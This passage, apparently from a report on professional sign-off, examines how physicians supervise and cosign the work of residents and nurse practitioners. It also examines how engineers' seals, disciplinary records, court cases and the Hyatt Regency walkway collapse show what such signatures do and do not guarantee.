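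The cap leaves time for review, but not much. If four residents each see a patient every half hour, the supervisor must review eight visits an hour, which allows seven and a half minutes for each. That is probably enough for a sore throat but tight for a patient with several chronic illnesses. None of the engineering rules described above limits how many projects one engineer may have in responsible charge, whereas a physician who bills under the exception while directing ten residents at once is plainly in breach.

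The timing of the review is just as important. The physician reviews the visit while it is happening or right after, when the patient may still be in the building. A physician who disagrees with a prescription can therefore usually change it before the patient takes the first dose.

### Direct supervision, indirect supervision and oversight

When nobody sends a bill, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), not Medicare, determines how closely a programme must supervise its residents. The ACGME accredits American residency programmes and defines three levels of supervision in its Common Program Requirements.

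- Direct supervision: the supervising physician is physically with the resident during the key portions of the encounter with the patient, or monitors the care as it happens through telecommunication technology.
- Indirect supervision: the supervising physician is not watching or listening, but is immediately available to guide the resident and can step in to supervise directly.
- Oversight: the supervising physician is available to review the care after the resident has delivered it, and gives feedback.

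These levels describe where the supervisor is and how quickly he or she can intervene, much like the letter codes surgeons use in veterans' hospitals. None of the levels requires a signature. A cosignature the next morning might document oversight, but it cannot provide supervision that was missing overnight.

First-year residents start under direct supervision, with the supervisor physically present. After that, the programme director and faculty decide how much authority each resident has earned. The director must evaluate residents against specific criteria, guided by the ACGME's Milestones, which describe the stages of progress in each specialty. A faculty committee reviews the evaluations at least twice a year and advises the director. The supervising physician then delegates parts of the care based on the patient's needs and the resident's skills.

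A resident therefore moves from one level of supervision to the next at different times for different tasks. A second-year resident might admit patients with pneumonia under indirect supervision but place a catheter in a large vein only with a supervisor at the bedside. An unusually sick patient can call for closer supervision of a task the resident normally does alone. In effect, the supervisor judges the resident, the task and the patient together, while the engineering rules mostly require the engineer to know the staff's abilities and control the decisions.

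Residents must also know the limits of their authority and when they may act independently. Programmes must specify when a resident must contact the supervising physician, such as when a patient is transferred to intensive care. This matters most at night, when supervisors can't correct a decision unless they hear of it. For many aspects of care, the ACGME allows a more senior resident or a fellow (a doctor in further specialty training) to supervise instead of a fully qualified specialist.

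Supervision that meets the ACGME's standards may not meet Medicare's conditions for billing. A senior resident who treats a patient alone, with the teaching physician available by phone, may be under proper indirect supervision, but under Medicare's general rule the teaching physician cannot bill for that encounter without personally performing the key portion later. The ACGME can cite a residency programme, place it on probation or withdraw its accreditation, but it does not discipline the individual supervisor or compensate a patient.

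### Who must sign a resident's hospital order

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions of participation. Section 482.24 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate each entry in the medical record. That person authenticates an entry by taking a specific action, such as entering a personal code, that verifies authorship or responsibility and confirms that the entry is accurate.

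Noridian, another Medicare contractor, quotes the section's next paragraph, on orders, in full in its *Order Authentication Requirements* (2018). The ordering practitioner must date, time and promptly authenticate the order. Another practitioner responsible for the patient may do so instead if state law and the hospital's rules allow it, so the federal text doesn't require two signatures.

A resident can be the ordering practitioner. *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008), a letter from CMS to the state agencies that inspect hospitals, corrected the belief that only the admitting physician could write orders. It listed residents among those who may do so if they are qualified, responsible for the patient's care and authorised by the hospital in accordance with state law. The signer of a drug order must be a practitioner who meets the same conditions, so a resident who does can sign alone.

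State law and hospital policy determine whether a supervisor must cosign. According to CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), where either requires supervisors to countersign residents' entries, the medical staff's own rules must set out the requirement and the process. Hospitals differ in what they require. Inova Fairfax's 2007 list of documents needing a cosignature included the admission history but not routine drug orders, so a resident there could have started a drug without the attending's signature.

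The federal conditions control what counts as a signature. The 2009 guidance rejects any system in which practitioners authenticate entries they cannot review, such as those not yet transcribed. A hospital may not treat a physician's silence as approval after a set number of days, and a physician may not lend a colleague a signature stamp or code. The signature must carry the date and time when the practitioner authenticated the entry, so a physician cannot backdate it.

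Like the engineering rule on digital signatures, these requirements protect the link between a name and a document, but they can't establish how carefully the person read it. A physician who clicks through forty entries in two minutes has still authenticated each one after its creation. The hospital conditions and the payment rules can also differ. In 2009, a hospital could accept a properly controlled rubber stamp under its conditions of participation, while Medicare's payment policy no longer allowed one.

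Federal rules once gave practitioners 48 hours to authenticate a verbal order, such as one a physician gives a nurse by telephone. *Conditions of Participation eases 48 hour requirement for signing orders*, a report from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, explains that the government dropped this limit where no state law sets a time frame. Practitioners must still authenticate these orders promptly, and state law or the hospital decides what "promptly" means.

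When inspectors find a breach, they cite the hospital, which must correct the breach or risk eventually being removed from Medicare. The hospital can discipline the physician.

### Nurse practitioners and the law of each state

A physician's role in a nurse practitioner's work depends mainly on state law, to which federal hospital rules largely defer. In the 2008 letter, CMS accepted drug orders from nurse practitioners if the orders were consistent with the practitioners' collaborative practice agreements, hospital policy and state law. When it revised the hospital rules in 2012, CMS also let hospitals admit nurse practitioners to the medical staff, with privileges to practise as far as state law allows.

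More than half the states now let nurse practitioners diagnose, treat and prescribe without a physician's agreement, at least once they have some experience. In Arizona and Washington, a nurse practitioner can open a clinic and prescribe under her own licence, and no physician has to read her charts. In Illinois, she needs 4,000 hours of clinical practice after certification and 250 hours of further education before she can work without a written agreement, and even then she needs a relationship with a physician to prescribe some controlled drugs. Medical residents also gain independence with experience, but their programmes judge each doctor individually instead of applying one threshold set by the legislature.

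Other states require a written agreement with a physician for as long as the nurse practitioner practises or prescribes. In Texas, she and the physician must agree on a plan for quality assurance that includes chart review and regular meetings, but they settle the number of charts between themselves. Some states fix a minimum by law:

- Missouri's statute on collaborative practice has required the physician to review at least 10 percent of the nurse practitioner's charts every fourteen days, and 20 percent of those in which she prescribed controlled substances.
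- Tennessee's medical board has required the supervising physician to review at least 20 percent of charts every thirty days. Within the same thirty days, the physician must also review and sign the record of any patient who received a controlled drug, whose prescription fell outside the agreed protocols, or who asked for a physician's review.
- Indiana has required a sample of at least 5 percent of charts and prescriptions, a duty that later featured in a malpractice case there.

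Legislatures and boards revise these figures often, so a physician has to check the current version. A physician who competently reads a random sample of charts will probably discover a repeated error but not an isolated one. Suppose a nurse practitioner sees 400 patients a month and the physician reads 40 charts chosen at random. If the nurse practitioner prescribes a wrong dose once that month, the physician has a one-in-ten chance of reading that chart. If she makes the same mistake with 40 patients because she has misunderstood the drug, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 percent.

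The calculation assumes a random sample. If the nurse practitioner picks the charts herself, she may unintentionally favor tidy ones. Tennessee's method partly avoids this problem because it requires a review after certain events, such as a controlled-drug prescription, whatever the sample contains. Even so, the physician's signature on the 40 charts supports at most a general judgment that the nurse practitioner prescribes safely, and is not a statement about the other 360.

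Enforcement falls mostly on individuals. A state board can discipline a nurse practitioner who practises without a required agreement, and a medical board can discipline a physician who signs one but neglects the reviews it requires.

### When a physician first sees the decision

In the earlier example, a resident admits a man with pneumonia at two in the morning, orders an intravenous antibiotic and signs the order electronically. A pharmacist may check the dose, and a nurse hangs the first bag at about three. Because the resident is a physician, a physician has made the decision before the patient receives the drug. But the teaching physician may not see the order until eight. If the antibiotic was a poor choice, he can change it for the next dose, but the patient has already gone five hours without the right one.

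The teaching physician could have learned of the case sooner if the resident had phoned, and the programme's rules would have required a call if the patient had been sick enough to need intensive care. Otherwise, the formal requirements applied in the morning. Under the 2011 manual, a teaching physician who wanted to bill for a late-night admission had to see the patient personally and take part in managing his care. The physician could refer to the resident's note instead of repeating it, but only if he agreed with it and the patient's condition had not changed. The bill carried the date he saw the patient. Depending on the hospital, he might also have had to cosign the admission note, but his name might never have appeared on the order for the antibiotic.

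When a rural nurse practitioner changes a patient's blood-pressure drug, the patient collects the tablets that afternoon and starts them the next day. In Arizona, no physician has to see the prescription. In Texas, whether one does depends on the plan she agreed with her physician. In Missouri, a physician has to read a tenth of her charts within two weeks, so this one will most likely go unread. It will probably go unread in Tennessee too, where a blood-pressure drug within the protocol triggers no special review and the chart has roughly a one-in-five chance of being selected. The first physician to learn of the change may be the one who treats the patient if he faints on the new dose.

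In both cases, the patient takes the drug before the supervisor signs. The engineering rules are written for the opposite order, because a contractor normally waits for sealed drawings before pouring concrete, and a few days' delay seldom hurts anyone. A patient with pneumonia cannot wait until morning for a second opinion on an antibiotic. Hospitals partly make up for this by approving some decisions in advance. Under a standing order, physicians agree on a protocol, a nurse starts the treatment when a patient meets the criteria, and the responsible practitioner signs afterwards. In the 2008 letter, CMS wrote that the timing of that signature should not get in the way of an emergency response. It also warned of harm if hospitals routinely expected nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. The advance review covers the protocol, but someone at the bedside still has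 to judge whether it fits the patient.

The table shows what each rule requires and when. A physician may be subject to several of them for the same patient.

| Rule | What it demands | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payment for teaching physicians (42 CFR 415.172) | Presence during the key portion, and a record that shows it | During the service | Loss of the fee; possible liability for a false claim |
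| Primary care exception (42 CFR 415.174) | No more than four residents, no other duties, and a review of every visit | During or immediately after each visit | Loss of the fee; possible liability for a false claim |
| Medicare payment for reading images and tests (42 CFR 415.180) | The physician's own reading, or a review of both the image and the resident's interpretation | Before billing | Loss of the fee |
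| ACGME supervision levels | Supervision that fits the resident, the task and the patient | During care, on call, or afterwards, according to the level | Action against the programme's accreditation |
| Hospital orders (42 CFR 482.24) | Authentication by the ordering practitioner or another responsible practitioner | Promptly, and often after treatment has begun | Citation of the hospital; in the end, loss of its place in Medicare |
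| State law or hospital policy on cosignature | A supervisor's second signature on the entries it covers | By the deadline in that law or policy | Hospital discipline, or the penalty under state law |
| Collaborative practice agreement with chart review | Review of a sample of the nurse practitioner's charts | Usually days or weeks after treatment | Discipline by the nursing or medical board |
| Independent nurse practitioner licence | No physician's review | Not applicable | None for the lack of a cosignature; the nurse practitioner answers to her own board |

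## What disciplinary and court records show about empty signatures

Engineering boards, Medicare auditors and courts have all dealt with professionals who signed for work they had not supervised. In many of these cases, signers got in trouble for failing to do what was required before signing, or for having no record of doing it, and nobody established that the work itself was bad.

### Lending a seal

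In January 2026, the U.S. Virgin Islands board that licenses engineers and surveyors suspended two engineers for six months because one had used the other's seal. Gilbert (2026), in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, reported that Francisco Nadal had let Wayne Callwood put Nadal's seal on land surveys meant for official recording. Nadal had not prepared, supervised or reviewed them. He testified that he held no surveyor's licence, had never visited the properties, and had not known that lending the seal was illegal. The board concluded that he knew of the misuse. It had evidence that in 2019 he had admitted to another board member that he was stamping surveys for Callwood.

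Callwood testified that a student had generated the seal on a computer and that it was part of the template he used for all his surveys. The seal had Nadal's registration number but misspelled his name. Unlike a rubber stamp, which an engineer has to apply to each sheet, the template put a seal on every survey before anyone had measured anything.

Both men must complete an eight-hour ethics course before the suspension ends, and then serve a year on probation. Neither may use any seal in the meantime. The complainant, land surveyor Lawrence Best, thought this too lenient. He was mainly concerned about accuracy and alleged that some property markers were far from their proper locations. Best had suggested that a qualified surveyor could check the field notes and raw data, but the board said it could not rule on accuracy without a court determination. It suspended both men without deciding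 whether any of the surveys was wrong.

Kentucky's board has also punished engineers for certifying work they did not supervise. *A Tough Lesson*, a summary of 20 disciplinary cases by the continuing-education company PDH-Pro, includes three such cases. In one, a drafting technician outside the engineer's control had prepared a plan, and the engineer first heard of the project when someone asked him to sign off on it. The board reprimanded him, fined him $5,000 and ordered him to take a 60-hour ethics course. It gave another engineer a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a 30-day suspension, and ordered the same course. The third lost his licence, but he had also helped an unlicensed person to practise and failed to cooperate with the board.

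PDH-Pro mentions no faulty design in any of the three cases. It also describes an engineer who lost his licence after falling short on training hours and ignoring the board's letters, so failure to respond may have contributed as much to the third engineer's penalty as use of the seal.

### Using a seal without permission

A plan stamper knowingly lends their seal, while a professional whose seal is used without permission has done nothing wrong. The Kentucky statute in FindLaw's *Grounds for denial of licensure and for disciplinary action* makes it one offence to certify a plan that the licensee neither prepared nor directly supervised, and a separate offence to apply another professional's seal to a plan which that professional did not prepare.

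A 2026 Oklahoma case concerned a forged seal. In 2025, the state health department had received an application to build a public bathing place at an apartment complex. The application named a licensed engineer, Wara Mendieta, but the signature did not match the one the engineering board had on file, and the seal appeared to have been altered. The contact email belonged to Ish & Associates, where Mendieta had worked for ten years until 2023. He complained to the board that he had neither prepared nor authorised the plans.

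The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026) reports the board's conclusion that the firm and a second respondent, Earnest Isch, had offered or performed engineering services without a current licence. The board also concluded that they had used a fraudulent seal, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, led the permitting authority to believe that an engineer was in responsible charge, and ignored the board's questions and subpoenas. In 2010 the board had fined each of them $5,000 and ordered Isch to stop practising without an active licence. This time it proposed fines of $20,000 each, and the Attorney General's office found the proposal consistent with state policy.

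An engineer named on a forged seal has not promised to answer for the work, whereas a plan stamper can at least sincerely make that promise. If the pool had been badly designed, the apartment owner could not have relied on the judgment of the person named on the plans or recovered money from them. Boards appear to regard forgery as a growing concern. According to NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026), the council has set up a working group on fraudulent seals.

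### Counting the cases on one board's list

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors lists the violation and penalty for ten people and firms in its *Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (2025) for the meeting of 14 August. Several broke more than one rule, so the table groups them by the main violation.

| Main violation | Respondents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Using a seal without its owner's permission | 4 | Cease-and-desist order, with $3,000 (two respondents) or $4,000 (two respondents) |
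| Aiding unlicensed practice | 1 | One-year probated suspension, ethics course and $5,035 |
| Misreporting continuing education | 2 | One-year probated suspension and $3,250; two-year probated suspension and $1,500; an ethics course for each |
| Releasing a survey without a seal, with inadequate title research | 1 | Two-year probated suspension, 30 hours of training and $3,000 |
| Practising engineering without a licence | 1 | Cease-and-desist order and $1,000 |
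| Misconduct already punished in another jurisdiction | 1 | Reprimand |

A probated suspension does not take effect as long as the licensee meets the board's conditions. The four respondents who used other people's seals had no licence to suspend, so the board could only fine them and order them to stop.

Nobody on the list was punished for an offense called plan stamping. The closest case is the engineer who aided unlicensed practice. The board also found that he had not taken reasonable care to keep his name or seal away from a venture he knew or should have known was acting dishonestly or breaking the rules. He may have sealed drawings he had not supervised, but the order does not describe the project. His penalty was much heavier than the reprimand and $1,500 that the state's published table sets for sealing work the engineer did not supervise.

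Forgery is also easier to prove than plan stamping. A board can ask the owner of the seal whether he gave permission, and he has every reason to cooperate. To prove plan stamping, the board has to reconstruct what the engineer did while others were drawing, and the best evidence is often in the engineer's own files. One meeting in one state is a small sample, but this difference would raise the share of forgery cases in other states too.

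The Kentucky Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *What's New* page reports 87 new investigative files and 92 resolutions in 2025. Of the resolutions, 56 were written admonishments, which the board does not count as discipline. Another 20 were formal penalties, made up of four revocations, three suspensions, and 13 reprimands, fines, probations or similar penalties. The board classifies resolutions by penalty, not by offence, so the figures don't show how many concerned seals. Published disciplinary cases are unusual, however, since the board issued almost three admonishments for every formal penalty.

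### The audits of teaching hospitals

A teaching physician must be present to bill Medicare for a resident's service, which gave auditors a specific requirement to check. In the 1990s, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Justice Department reviewed bills from physicians' group practices at teaching hospitals.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Status Report*, the medical records for a significant number of bills from the University of Pennsylvania's practice did not show that one of its physicians was present when the resident treated the patient. Other bills were upcoded, meaning they were for more complex care than the patient had received. The practice agreed to pay more than $30 million for claims submitted from 1989 to 1994 and to carry out a corrective action plan.

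The audit could not show how often physicians signed without taking part, because a physician who spent an hour at the bedside but did not document it left the same record as one who signed from an office across the street. Medicare requires physicians to document their involvement, so the group had no right to the fee in either case.

Pennsylvania settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the government went on to audit other teaching hospitals. By April 1998 it had resolved five more audits, three of which ended in settlements totalling more than $37 million. Medical schools disagreed with the inspector general about which billing and documentation standards had applied in the years under review, and accused the Justice Department of using the threat of lawsuits to coerce settlements.

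GAO's *Concerns With Physicians at Teaching Hospitals (PATH) Audits* (1998), a review by Congress's audit agency, largely supported the inspector general on the law. GAO concluded that physical presence was a longstanding condition of payment, and that physicians still had to document their personal involvement even though the government had not always communicated or enforced the condition consistently. GAO also found the method reasonable in the three audits it examined, and saw no sign that reviewers had applied later documentation guidance to earlier years.

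GAO was more critical of how the government chose hospitals and calculated what they owed. The inspector general had planned to audit every major teaching hospital, which GAO thought slow and expensive. When competing demands and other factors led the office to reduce the number, it still did not focus on the hospitals most likely to have problems. GAO also found a substantial difference between the errors auditors identified and the sums institutions agreed to repay. In essence, the Justice Department had used results from one year of inpatient services to estimate potential false claims for all physician services over several years.

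The $30 million settlement is therefore a poor measure of how many patients residents treated alone. It included damages, covered upcoding as well as missing documentation, and came from a negotiation in which both sides wanted to avoid a trial. GAO's preferred approach would have recovered money more efficiently but would have been an even worse measure of how common the problem was, because auditing only the worst hospitals overstates the average.

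### The physician who read none of the charts

Robert Ratts, a patient of the Indiana nurse practitioner Dena Barger, died on 30 March 2009. He had a history of depression, suicide attempts and abuse of several drugs. In the three months before his death, Barger prescribed him methadone, Lortab (which contains the opioid hydrocodone), the sedative Xanax, lithium and an antidepressant. An autopsy attributed his death to pneumonia complicating a mixed drug interaction.

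Barger owned her clinic, but Indiana law did not let her prescribe without a collaborative practice agreement. She paid Dr John Collip to enter into one, and his name appeared with hers on the clinic's prescription forms. The agreement required him to review at least 5 percent of her charts every week and to document her prescribing practices. He admitted that he never complied. According to counsel, he read none of her charts, only a limited selection of her notes. The notes worried him because of the amount of narcotics she prescribed, and he suggested that she attend a seminar on the subject. He did not follow up, and he did not end the agreement, though he knew that doing so would end her power to prescribe.

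He also had agreements with eleven or twelve other nurse practitioners and worked ninety hours a week as a family physician. If thirteen nurse practitioners each saw 80 patients a week, reviewing 5 percent of their charts would mean reading 52 a week, which at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours.

Ratts's mother sued both Barger and Collip. Collip had never treated Ratts or seen his records, and he argued that he therefore owed him nothing. Writing for the Court of Appeals of Indiana, Baker (2015), in *Collip v. Ratts*, held that a physician who enters into such an agreement owes the nurse practitioner's patients reasonable care in carrying it out. The court weighed three factors from an earlier Indiana case:

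- Relationship: Collip had no contract with Ratts, but he admitted that the services he had promised Barger were necessary to protect her patients.
- Foreseeability: a patient who dies partly from a mixture of prescribed drugs has suffered just the kind of harm one would expect if nobody oversees the prescribing.
- Public policy: the legislature required the agreements largely to keep patients safe, so it cannot have intended physicians to be "mere rubber stamps".

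On the last point, the court considered how physicians would behave if Collip were right. A physician who never opened a chart could avoid responsibility by saying he had not seen the patient's record, so physicians would have a reason not to look. Collip replied that they would still have an incentive to do the reviews, because the nurse practitioner could enforce the contract. The court thought it "ludicrous" to expect her to sue for more supervision of herself.

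The court reached the same result under a principle of American tort law: someone who undertakes a service for one person may be liable to a third if the service is necessary to protect the third person and he performs it carelessly. Collip cited two recent cases in which Indiana's Supreme Court had limited this principle. In one, it held that a national fraternity was not responsible for the safety of new members because it had not undertaken to supervise its local chapter directly. In Collip's case, the court agreed that a defendant's duty depends on what he undertook to do, but Collip had undertaken to oversee Barger's prescribing.

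Collip also warned that liability would drive physicians out of these agreements and reduce patients' access to care. The court answered that it was not making physicians the guarantors of nurse practitioners. A physician who reads the required share of charts and sees nothing troubling has not breached the duty, even if the nurse practitioner's negligence harms a patient. This answer is persuasive up to a point, since physicians are liable for their own neglect but can supervise at little risk if they have the time. Liability would still discourage a physician with thirteen agreements and a ninety-hour week, which seems to be what the court wanted.

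The court decided only that Collip had a duty, leaving for a later stage whether he had breached it and whether the breach had caused the death. Causation could have been difficult to prove. If Ratts visited the clinic once a month from January to March and Collip had read a random 5 percent of charts each week, he would have had about a 14 percent chance of reading about at least one of those visits. Ratts's mother might have had a better argument from what Collip did see. It had already worried him, and reading more charts would probably have shown him more of the same pattern, which he could have acted on before Ratts died.

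### An agreement without a duty

Two years earlier, in *Harper v. Hippensteel*, the same court had ruled the other way. A patient of another Indiana nurse practitioner had died of a blood clot in the lungs. The nurse practitioner's collaborating physician, Dr Gerry Hippensteel, had also agreed to review 5 percent of her records each week. He had never seen the patient, discussed him with the nurse practitioner or read his records. Hippensteel said he first heard of the patient two years after the death, when the family named Hippensteel in a complaint.

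In *Harper v. Hippensteel*, the court (Bradford, 2013) rejected the family's argument that the agreement by itself made Hippensteel the patient's physician. A doctor's duty in malpractice normally arises from a relationship with the patient, and forming that relationship requires the doctor to do something for the patient. The agreement also preserved the nurse practitioner's independent judgment and provided that it did not increase the physician's liability for her decisions.

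The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, and one judge, Bailey, joined both. Ratts's mother conceded that Collip was not her son's physician but argued that he had promised to do a job meant to protect patients and had not done it. The family in the Harper case did not make that argument, and Bradford's opinion does not mention whether Hippensteel had done his weekly reviews, a question that would have been important under the 2015 reasoning.

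It is still unclear whether a disclaimer like Hippensteel's would protect a physician who never reads a chart. The disclaimer covered the nurse practitioner's decisions, and failing to review her work is the physician's own decision. But the 2015 court based the scope of a physician's duty on the terms of the agreement, so a more carefully drafted contract might require less of the physician.

### Lawsuits against supervisors who never saw the patient

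Summer Ghaith and Rachel Lindor, of the Mayo Clinic, studied 144 malpractice cases from 1985 to 2020 that involved nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who also treat patients under a physician's supervision. The cases took a median of five years to resolve, and the most common allegations were failure to diagnose, procedural errors and failure to treat.

The medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reported that 96 of the cases named the supervising physician. The physician had seen the patient in five cases, had heard about the patient in 17, and had not been involved in the visit in 71. In the other 51, the physician's involvement was unclear. Kusterbeck presents these counts as a breakdown of the 96, but they add up to 144, so they must cover all the cases. The physician was known to have seen or heard about the patient in only about one case in seven.

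The supervising physician was not liable in 37.5 percent of the cases, settled in 27.8 percent, and was found negligent in 25.7 percent. The outcome was unknown in the rest. Kusterbeck does not break the outcomes down by how involved the supervisor was, so they do not show whether physicians who stayed away did worse in court than those who examined the patient. They also do not give the risk per supervised patient, because the study does not count visits that never led to a lawsuit.

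One case she describes shows that being told about a patient may not be enough to supervise the care. A physician assistant in an emergency department saw a patient with leg pain, ordered an ultrasound and told the supervising physician that he suspected a skin infection. The physician didn't examine the patient, who went home. The patient actually had a blocked artery and returned that night, unresponsive. A jury awarded $5 million against both the physician assistant and the physician, and the physician's failure to examine the patient was a pivotal factor.

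Lindor thinks many emergency physicians misjudge this risk. Some assume they are safe if their state lets nurse practitioners practise independently, but their hospital or physician group may still require them to supervise. A nurse practitioner who is used to working alone may then ask for advice less often, while the physician remains responsible. Lindor recommends giving physicians time to supervise during the shift, not just time to sign charts at the end.

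Electronic systems also often enter the name of the physician on duty automatically, even when only a nurse practitioner or physician assistant saw the patient, according to Melanie Heniff, an emergency physician and lawyer at Indiana University. If local rules require a physician to sign such a chart, she suggests adding that the chart was "reviewed and signed as required" and that the physician did not see the patient. This note would not excuse a physician who should have seen the patient, but it makes clear that the signature covers only a review of the chart.

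### Why the records cannot show how common the practice is

Boards and auditors could act without a bad outcome. The Virgin Islands board declined to rule on whether the surveys were accurate, and Pennsylvania's physicians repaid fees whether or not any patient had suffered. Some discipline follows a disaster, and Missouri revoked the licences of engineers responsible for the Hyatt Regency walkways that collapsed in Kansas City. Courts almost always need an injury before they can hear a case, but an Indiana physician's duty was to do the reviews he had promised, and a bad result alone did not breach it.

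How cases reach a board affects which offences appear on its lists. PDH-Pro says Kentucky's system responds to complaints, yet most of the 20 cases it summarises involve missing continuing education. A late licence renewal there automatically triggers an audit of the engineer's training records. PDH-Pro describes no similar trigger for an engineer's seals, so plan stamping comes to light only if someone who knows about it complains.

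The people who know about an empty signature are often the ones who benefit from it. Callwood got his surveys sealed and Barger could write prescriptions, so neither had reason to object. In the Virgin Islands, the admission to a board member in 2019 did not lead to a hearing. The case began with Best's complaint in 2023, which he pursued with his own lawyer at his own expense. In Indiana, Collip's missed reviews reached the courts only after a patient had died.

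Callwood's defence was that "everyone does it". The board found no support for this claim, and the published cases don't show whether it is true. To test it, a board would have to pick sealed drawings at random, including sound ones that nobody had complained about, and ask each engineer for the correspondence, mark-ups and calculations from the design period. The teaching hospital audits came closest to this because the reviewers examined bills that no patient had disputed, but they could see only what physicians had written down.

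## What accident investigations show about sealed work

Unlike licensing boards, accident investigators start with a structure that has fallen. Detailed official reports cover the collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City in 1981 and of a university footbridge in Miami in 2018. In both cases, an engineer of record was responsible for the design, and a joint failed under little more than the structure's own weight.

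### Two rods in place of one

On 17 July 1981, about a year after the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City opened, up to 2,000 people gathered in its atrium for a dance contest. The fourth-floor walkway fell onto the second-floor walkway hanging directly below it, and both hit the lobby floor. The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause. Its report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), lists 113 dead and 186 injured. Later accounts put the deaths at 114.

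Each walkway had four spans, which met at three steel cross beams. The fabricator had made each beam by welding two steel channels into a hollow box. A steel rod ran through the beam near each end, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up.

On the engineers' drawings, each rod ran in one piece from the roof, through the fourth-floor beam, down to the second-floor beam. Havens Steel Company, the fabricator, replaced these with two sets of rods in its shop drawings, the detailed sheets used to cut and drill the parts. One set ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams, and the other, four inches further in, ran from there to the second-floor beams. Havens dated the sheets January and February 1979. The engineering firm and Havens later disputed what they had told each other about the change, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*.

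Engineers size a joint for its design load, which is the weight of the structure plus the weight of the crowd that the design rules assume. A typical span of the fourth-floor walkway had a calculated weight of 16,500 pounds. The assumed crowd, at 100 pounds per square foot, added 24,100 pounds, for a total of 40,600. Each cross beam carried half the span on either side of it, or one full span in total, and divided that load between two rods. The nut at each end of a beam therefore had to support about 20,300 pounds.

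With one continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway. The load from the second-floor walkway passes up the rod without resting on that beam. The top of the rod carries both walkways, but no nut carries more than 20,300 pounds. With two rods, the lower rod hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam has to hold up 20,300 pounds from each walkway. The National Bureau of Standards put the load on the worst-placed connection at 40,700 pounds.

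When two climbers hold on to the same rope, each climber's grip supports one person. If the lower climber lets go and hangs from the upper climber's belt, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper climber's grip has to support both people.

### How weak the connection was

The Bureau's engineers loaded replica beams and beams from the hotel in the laboratory until they failed, then compared the results with the strength expected of a connection designed to the Kansas City building code. That code relied on a national steel specification with a safety factor of at least 1.67 for this kind of connection, so a connection with a design load of 40,700 pounds should have held at least 68,000.

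| Connection under the fourth-floor walkway | One continuous rod, as on the engineers' drawings | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Least strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Estimated strength as a share of expected strength | 60% | 27% |

On the evening of the collapse, the most heavily loaded connection carried an estimated 21,400 pounds. The walkways' own weight accounted for 18,900 pounds of that, and the people on them for at most 2,500. Investigators estimated from a television crew's videotape that no more than about 63 people were on the two walkways. The weight of the structure alone was almost as much as the connections could hold, so once one failed, the others could not carry its load.

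The change of rods made the collapse possible, but the original design was also unsound. Its connections could hold barely more than the design load, with almost none of the required safety margin. They would still have held that evening, when the people and the structure together put no more than 11,500 pounds on any second-floor connection. The upper rods were also too thin to meet the code in both designs, because the top of each rod carried both walkways.

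The evidence for these findings is strong. The Bureau weighed pieces of the wreckage and ruled out poor materials and workmanship as significant causes. *Hyatt‐Regency Walkway Collapse*, in the *Journal of Structural Engineering*, reported separate tests on replicas that generally agreed with the Bureau's conclusions. But the Bureau could not obtain the original design calculations, so its report cannot show what the engineers had worked out before issuing the drawings.

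### A change after the seal

The seal on the structural drawings belonged to Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International. Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer who worked for him, ran the project. Havens's shop drawings bore stamps indicating that the contractor, the architect and the structural engineer had reviewed them. But neither Gillum nor Duncan had reviewed them, although the firm's policy required it, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*. Duncan had approved the change to two rods and vouched for its soundness without doing the work he later admitted was needed to confirm it.

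Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative commission issued a 442-page decision with 180 numbered findings of fact, and the board revoked both engineers' registrations and the firm's certificate. The engineers challenged only five of the findings, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988).

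Duncan testified that he had intended the fabricator, Havens, to design the connections. Engineers often delegate this work, and Havens employed engineers who could have done it. But an engineer who delegates it has to show that on the drawings, and the commission found that Duncan's drawings indicated the reverse. They also left out load information that had appeared in his preliminary sketches. Havens assumed the connection was already designed and drew its sheets accordingly, and apparently nobody calculated whether the connection would hold.

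Duncan's defence would probably have failed even if his drawings had been clear. The court accepted that a structural engineer may leave the design of a connection to the fabricator, but the engineer remains responsible for its adequacy. A legal column in STRUCTURE magazine likewise describes this duty as non-delegable. The court upheld a finding that Duncan had shown conscious indifference to his duty, from the first design to his assurances about the two rods.

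The commission made four findings against Gillum. It found that he had assumed responsibility for Duncan's acts and omissions by applying his seal, and that he was grossly negligent himself because he sealed a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone had. It also found that he had acted unprofessionally by refusing to take responsibility for the entire engineering project, and that he was guilty of misconduct over a review of the atrium design that the architect had requested. The finding of gross negligence still lets a signer rely on colleagues to some extent, as did the NSPE panel's softened ruling on the chief engineer, but Gillum's confidence in Duncan was not enough because nobody had reviewed the drawing.

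A fabricator can depart from a sealed document without altering it. Gillum's seal remained on drawings of a one-rod design that nobody built. The Model Rules require an engineer to seal revisions to a sealed document, but Havens made its change on separate sheets, where it looked minor because the beams, nuts and rod diameter all stayed the same. To notice the problem, a reviewer had to ask where the weight of the lower walkway would go. Judging how serious it was also required knowing the connection's strength, which the engineers had not established for the original design either.

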